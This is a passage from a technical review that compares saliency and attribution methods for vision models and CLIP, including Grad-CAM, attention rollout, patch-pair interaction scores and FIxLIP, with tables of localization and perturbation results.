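| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.102 / 0.509 / 0.909 | 0.162 / 0.709 / 0.927 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.141 / 0.671 / 0.944 | 0.206 / 0.938 / 0.937 |
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.244 / 0.770 / 0.855 | 0.116 / 0.656 / 0.792 |

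For all four models, the map that overlapped the defect better had the worse deletion score. For three of the four, however, it had the better insertion score, so the evidence against overlap is mixed. The two tests probably conflict because a blank patch on a product can look like a defect. Removing the real defect would then leave the model's confidence high, which would worsen the deletion scores of the maps that highlighted it. Jia and colleagues also trained each model only once for this experiment, which is another reason for caution.

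Patches also interact, so there may be no single ranking that is right at every step of a removal test. Suppose a model adds 1 to the "dog" score if the muzzle or the ears are visible, and 0.2 if the collar is visible. If only one patch is removed, removing the collar lowers the score most, because either the muzzle or the ears alone are enough to add the 1. If two are removed, removing the muzzle and the ears lowers it most. A map that ranks the collar first therefore does best after one removal and badly after two, and a map that ranks it last does the opposite.

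### A medical example

*TransUNet-GradCAM* (Asare, Sagoe and colleagues, 2025) compares overlap and perturbation scores for a network that outlines diabetic foot ulcers in clinical photos. The network has convolutional layers at both ends and six transformer layers in the middle. The paper compares Grad-CAM, computed from convolutional features, with rollout through the transformer layers.

| Measure | Grad-CAM | Attention rollout |
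|---|---|---|
| Share of the map's brightness inside the wound | 0.871 | 0.102 |
| Brightest point inside the wound | 0.959 | 0.866 |
| IoU after thresholding | 0.011 | 0.053 |
| Insertion score minus deletion score | −0.116 | −0.069 |

Grad-CAM scored best on two of the three localization measures, and rollout scored best on the third and on the perturbation test. Grad-CAM's IoU was very low even though a high share of its brightness fell inside the wound, which could happen if it marked only a tiny spot there.

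Asare and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM shows the wound better and that rollout is more faithful to the model. The evidence for rollout's faithfulness is weak. The difference in faithfulness scores was statistically significant over 200 images (p = 0.038) but small, at 0.15 standard deviations. Both scores were also negative, but a random ranking should score about zero if the curves cover the whole range of removal. If they do, both maps ranked the pixels worse than chance, with rollout closer to chance than Grad-CAM.

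Rollout also covers only the transformer layers, and the task may not need them. When Asare and colleagues retrained the network without these layers, its overlap with the experts' outlines didn't change significantly. The original network may still have used them, but a map of their attention doesn't necessarily show what determined the output. The example shows that one map can score better than another on localization and worse on perturbation, but not that the map with the better perturbation score was a good explanation.

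### Three meanings of "faithful"

Some of the disagreement arises because people use "faithful" for three different properties. A map can be additive, meaning its patch scores add up to the model's score. It can predict removal, meaning its scores match the effect of removing patches. Or it can trace the mechanism, meaning it follows the steps by which the model reached its output.

These properties can require different maps. For example, a model might give a "dog" score of 1 if it detects a muzzle or ears, but check for ears only if it finds no muzzle. In a photo with both, additivity requires only that the two patches' scores add up to 1, so 0.5 each would satisfy it. Removing either patch alone doesn't change the model's score, so a map of single removals gives both patches 0. A map of the mechanism gives the muzzle 1 and the ears 0, because the model never used the ears.

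| Method | Additivity | Predicting removal | Tracing the mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch contribution | Yes, except for the terms it omits | Not guaranteed, but close to the best in tests on CLIP | Exact for the step into the class token, but omits indirect effects |
| LeGrad | No | Not guaranteed, but close to the best in tests on CLIP | Sensitivity of each layer's own score, not of the final score |
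| Gradient-weighted relevancy | No, because it discards negative values | Third in tests on CLIP | Attention through all layers, but only for small changes |
| Relevance propagation | Yes, up to scale, under its own sharing rules | Not tested in the CLIP comparison above | All layers, but the sharing rules are design choices |
| Attention rollout | No | Poor in tests on CLIP | Attention weights only |
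| Grad-CAM | No | Poor in most tests on CLIP | One layer only |

Additivity is the easiest property to prove, but it guarantees little by itself. A map that gave each of the 196 patches an equal share of the score would add up perfectly and explain nothing. The additivity of patch contributions is more informative because the model computed each term. Even so, a patch's contribution may not predict the effect of removing it. In the worked example, the muzzle contributed a third of the similarity, but deleting its term lowered the similarity by only about 4%.

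None of the perturbation results test whether patch-contribution heatmaps trace the model's mechanism. A method can predict the effect of removing image regions well without using the model's internals, as RISE did on the wafer images. Testing a claim about mechanism requires intervening on internal parts of the model, as Gandelsman and colleagues did with the location heads.

### Scores for pairs of words and patches

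All the maps discussed so far give each patch one score. Two groups argue that this isn't enough to explain CLIP, because its similarity score depends on combinations of image and text features.

Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, derive a score for every pair of a patch and a word. Let $f(a,b)$ be CLIP's score for image $a$ and caption $b$, computed as an inner product. They choose two uninformative inputs for comparison, a black image $r_a$ and a caption of padding tokens $r_b$, and show that

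$$f(a,b)-f(r_a,b)-f(a,r_b)+f(r_a,r_b)=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}$$

$$A_{ij}=(a-r_a)_i\left(\sum_k J^{a}_{ki}\,J^{b}_{kj}\right)(b-r_b)_j$$

$J^{a}_{ki}$ is the rate at which entry $k$ of the image embedding changes with image feature $i$, averaged along a straight line from the black image to the real one. $J^{b}_{kj}$ is the corresponding average for the caption. The two averages can be computed separately because each encoder processes only its own input. Summing $A_{ij}$ over the features of each patch and word gives a score for each patch-word pair. A user can then select "dog" in a longer caption and see which patches match that word.

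The pair scores add up to the left-hand side of the first equation, which equals CLIP's score only if the three terms with uninformative inputs are close to zero. Suppose CLIP gives the photo and caption a score of 0.30, the black image with the caption 0.12, the photo with the empty caption 0.10, and the black image with the empty caption 0.08. The pair scores then add up to 0.16, about half of the 0.30 they are meant to explain.

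*Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* takes a different approach. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, introduce FIxLIP, which hides random sets of patches and words, records CLIP's score each time, and fits a formula to the results:

$$\hat\nu(M)=e_0+\sum_{i\in M}e_i+\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq M}e_{\{i,j\}}$$

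$M$ is the set of patches and words left visible. Each patch or word has its own score $e_i$, and each pair has an interaction score $e_{\{i,j\}}$, including pairs of two patches or two words. FIxLIP is therefore designed to predict the effect of removing patches and words directly. It needs far more computation than a patch-contribution heatmap, since the main experiments used about two million similarity scores per explanation. Baniecki and colleagues reduce the computation by encoding the masked images and masked texts separately and then comparing every image with every text. The 2026 paper *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* applies the same approach to a medical version of CLIP.

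Baniecki and colleagues tested whether explanations can tell several objects apart. They combined four ImageNet pictures into one image and wrote a prompt naming one to four of the objects. The interaction should be positive between a word and the object it names, and negative between a word and anything else. The score is the share of the total interaction strength that has the correct sign. A random explanation scores 0.25.

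| Method | 1 object | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer and colleagues, 2021 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Moeller and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, 70% visible on average | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

With four objects, the methods that give one score per patch were barely better than chance. This was almost inevitable, because they produce one map for the whole prompt and the test requires matching each word to its region. A user of patch contributions would normally avoid this problem by computing a separate map for each object name, but each map then explains CLIP's score for that name rather than for the full prompt. Baniecki and colleagues didn't test patch contributions.

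Moeller and colleagues' method did best with two or more objects, but it did badly when Baniecki and colleagues removed and inserted patches and words in the order it implied. Baniecki and colleagues say this is because it leaves out individual effects and interactions within the image or within the text. In this case, on CLIP itself, the method that best matched words to objects was a poor guide to what CLIP's score depended on.

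Integrated gradients, a standard method that averages gradients between a reference input and the real one, can be applied to CLIP. Once the text is fixed, CLIP's score is an ordinary function of the image, so a method that gives each patch one score can explain it, although the map can't separate the effects of different words. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) goes too far in concluding from the role of interactions that integrated gradients can't be applied to models such as CLIP.

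Interactions between patches are harder to avoid. Baniecki and colleagues prove that FIxLIP's scores can be reduced to one number per patch or word:

$$e_i+p\sum_{j\ne i}e_{\{i,j\}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that each other patch or word is visible. In the example where either the muzzle or the ears are enough, each has a score of 1 on its own and their interaction is −1, so each gets a single score of $1-p$. This is 0.3 if 70% of the rest is visible on average, and 0.7 if only 30% is. The muzzle's score therefore depends on how much of the rest of the photo is assumed to be visible. FIxLIP's results on CLIP also depended on $p$. The version fitted with $p=0.7$ did better while less than half of the input was missing, and the version fitted with $p=0.3$ did better when more was missing.

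A patch-contribution heatmap doesn't require this choice because it describes only the intact photo. For the same reason, it can't show that two patches are substitutes for each other, which a user would need to know to predict the effect of covering one of them.

Pair scores can also reveal errors that a mask would hide. In one of Baniecki and colleagues' examples, the strongest interaction is between the word "doll" in the caption and an image patch that reads "dollar". An overlap test would count that patch as an error in the heatmap, even though CLIP made the error.
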